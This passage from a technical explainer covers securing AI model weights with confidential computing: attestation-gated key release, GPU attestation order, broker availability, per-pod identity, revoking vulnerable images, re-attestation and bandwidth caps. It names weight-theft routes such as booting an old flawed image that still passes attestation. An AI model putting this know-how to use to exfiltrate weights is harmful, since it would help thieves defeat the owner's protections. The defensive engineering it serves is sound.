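Targon, the network of rented servers described earlier, works this way. Patidar and colleagues explain that an agent in the initial ramdisk sends a TDX quote to the company's broker, which releases the disk key if the measurements match. The agent then unlocks the disk, and the guest attests its GPUs only after it finishes booting.

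This order is safe as long as the disk key unlocks only the operating system. If a customer's weights are also on that disk, the next restart makes them readable before anyone has checked the GPUs. The owner should therefore use two keys. The broker can release the disk key on CPU evidence alone, but should release M only when the whole policy passes.

In EnclaveX, Schambach and colleagues add another stage. After the key service approves the virtual machine and the GPUs, it issues a signing key to a module in the guest's kernel. The module measures the AI program and signs the result, and the service releases decryption keys only if that measurement is also correct. This helps when the program arrives after boot.

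Red Hat avoids the early-boot problem by putting both the Trustee agent and the NVIDIA driver in the initial ramdisk. The guest can attest its GPU before it downloads the container, so even the key that decrypts the container image can depend on GPU evidence.

The GPU must also be in its ready state to run the model. In NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide for confidential containers, the attestation agent switches the GPU to ready as part of remote attestation. It matters little whether M arrives just before or just after the switch, as long as both happen only after a good attestation result.

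### Restarts and many machines

A guest loses its private key when it shuts down, so it can't reuse the wrapped copy of M from its last run. It has to generate a new key pair and go through attestation again. The 60 GB file doesn't change. If the owner starts 100 guests, the broker wraps the same 32-byte key 100 times.

The broker therefore has to be available whenever a guest starts. NVIDIA's Kubernetes architecture leaves it to the operator to configure backup copies of Trustee. If the owner runs several copies of the broker, the copies have to share a record of the nonces they have issued, or one will reject a request that began with another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to decrypt the weights. That makes theft harder, but it suits a model that starts once a month much better than a service that adds and removes machines all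 day.

Large systems also tend to run several workloads on one machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that C8s pods sharing a confidential VM all have the same launch measurement, so a broker that checked only this measurement would let any pod obtain any other pod's secrets. The operator may control Kubernetes, so the broker can't rely on it to identify the requesting pod. Instead, the broker uses the separate attested identity that C8s gives each workload. A pod with the wrong container image or command-line arguments gets no key.

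The arguments matter because they can change what approved software does. For example, a model server might have an option that writes the loaded weights to another location.

Updates create a different risk. While the owner replaces an old guest image with a new one, the policy has to accept both. Afterwards the owner must remove the old measurements from the list in condition 2, especially if the old image had a security flaw. Otherwise the operator can start the old image, which still passes attestation, and use the flaw to steal M. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". An approved image may also turn out to be vulnerable months later, so the owner should review the list regularly and remove the measurements of any unsafe images.

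### After the key is out

Once a guest has the decryption key M, the owner can delete the broker's copy or change the policy, but this only stops future requests. The running guest has M and the weights in its memory, and the GPU has its own copy of the weights. Neither needs the broker again until the guest restarts.

Changing the key doesn't help much if M has leaked. The owner can encrypt the weights under a new key and upload the new file, but the operator may have kept the old file, which M still decrypts. Even without M, an attacker can store the encrypted file and hope to break the encryption or steal the key later.

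The owner can make approval temporary by building the guest to attest again at regular intervals and erase the weights if the broker refuses. This works only while the guest runs the owner's code as written, because an attacker who has taken over the guest can prevent the erasure. The operator can also pause an uncompromised guest before it erases the weights, although its memory stays encrypted during the pause.

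If one of Targon's guests fails its regular re-attestation, the platform marks it offline and moves its work to other machines. Patidar and colleagues don't describe erasing the failed guest's memory, so the measure keeps new work away from a suspect machine but doesn't recover weights already on it.

An owner who logs every key release can at least see which guests received M. If somebody discovers a flaw in an image, the owner can work out which machines ran that image and whether the weights were exposed.

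The owner can also limit how quickly the weights can be copied out. Anthropic suggests capping the outgoing bandwidth of servers that hold plaintext weights. At 1 MB per second, an intruder would need almost 17 hours to copy the 60 GB model, which gives the owner time to notice and shut the server down. The cap has to be enforced somewhere the intruder can't change it. In the running example, that rules out the operator's network. A cap inside the guest also fails if the intruder controls the guest's kernel.
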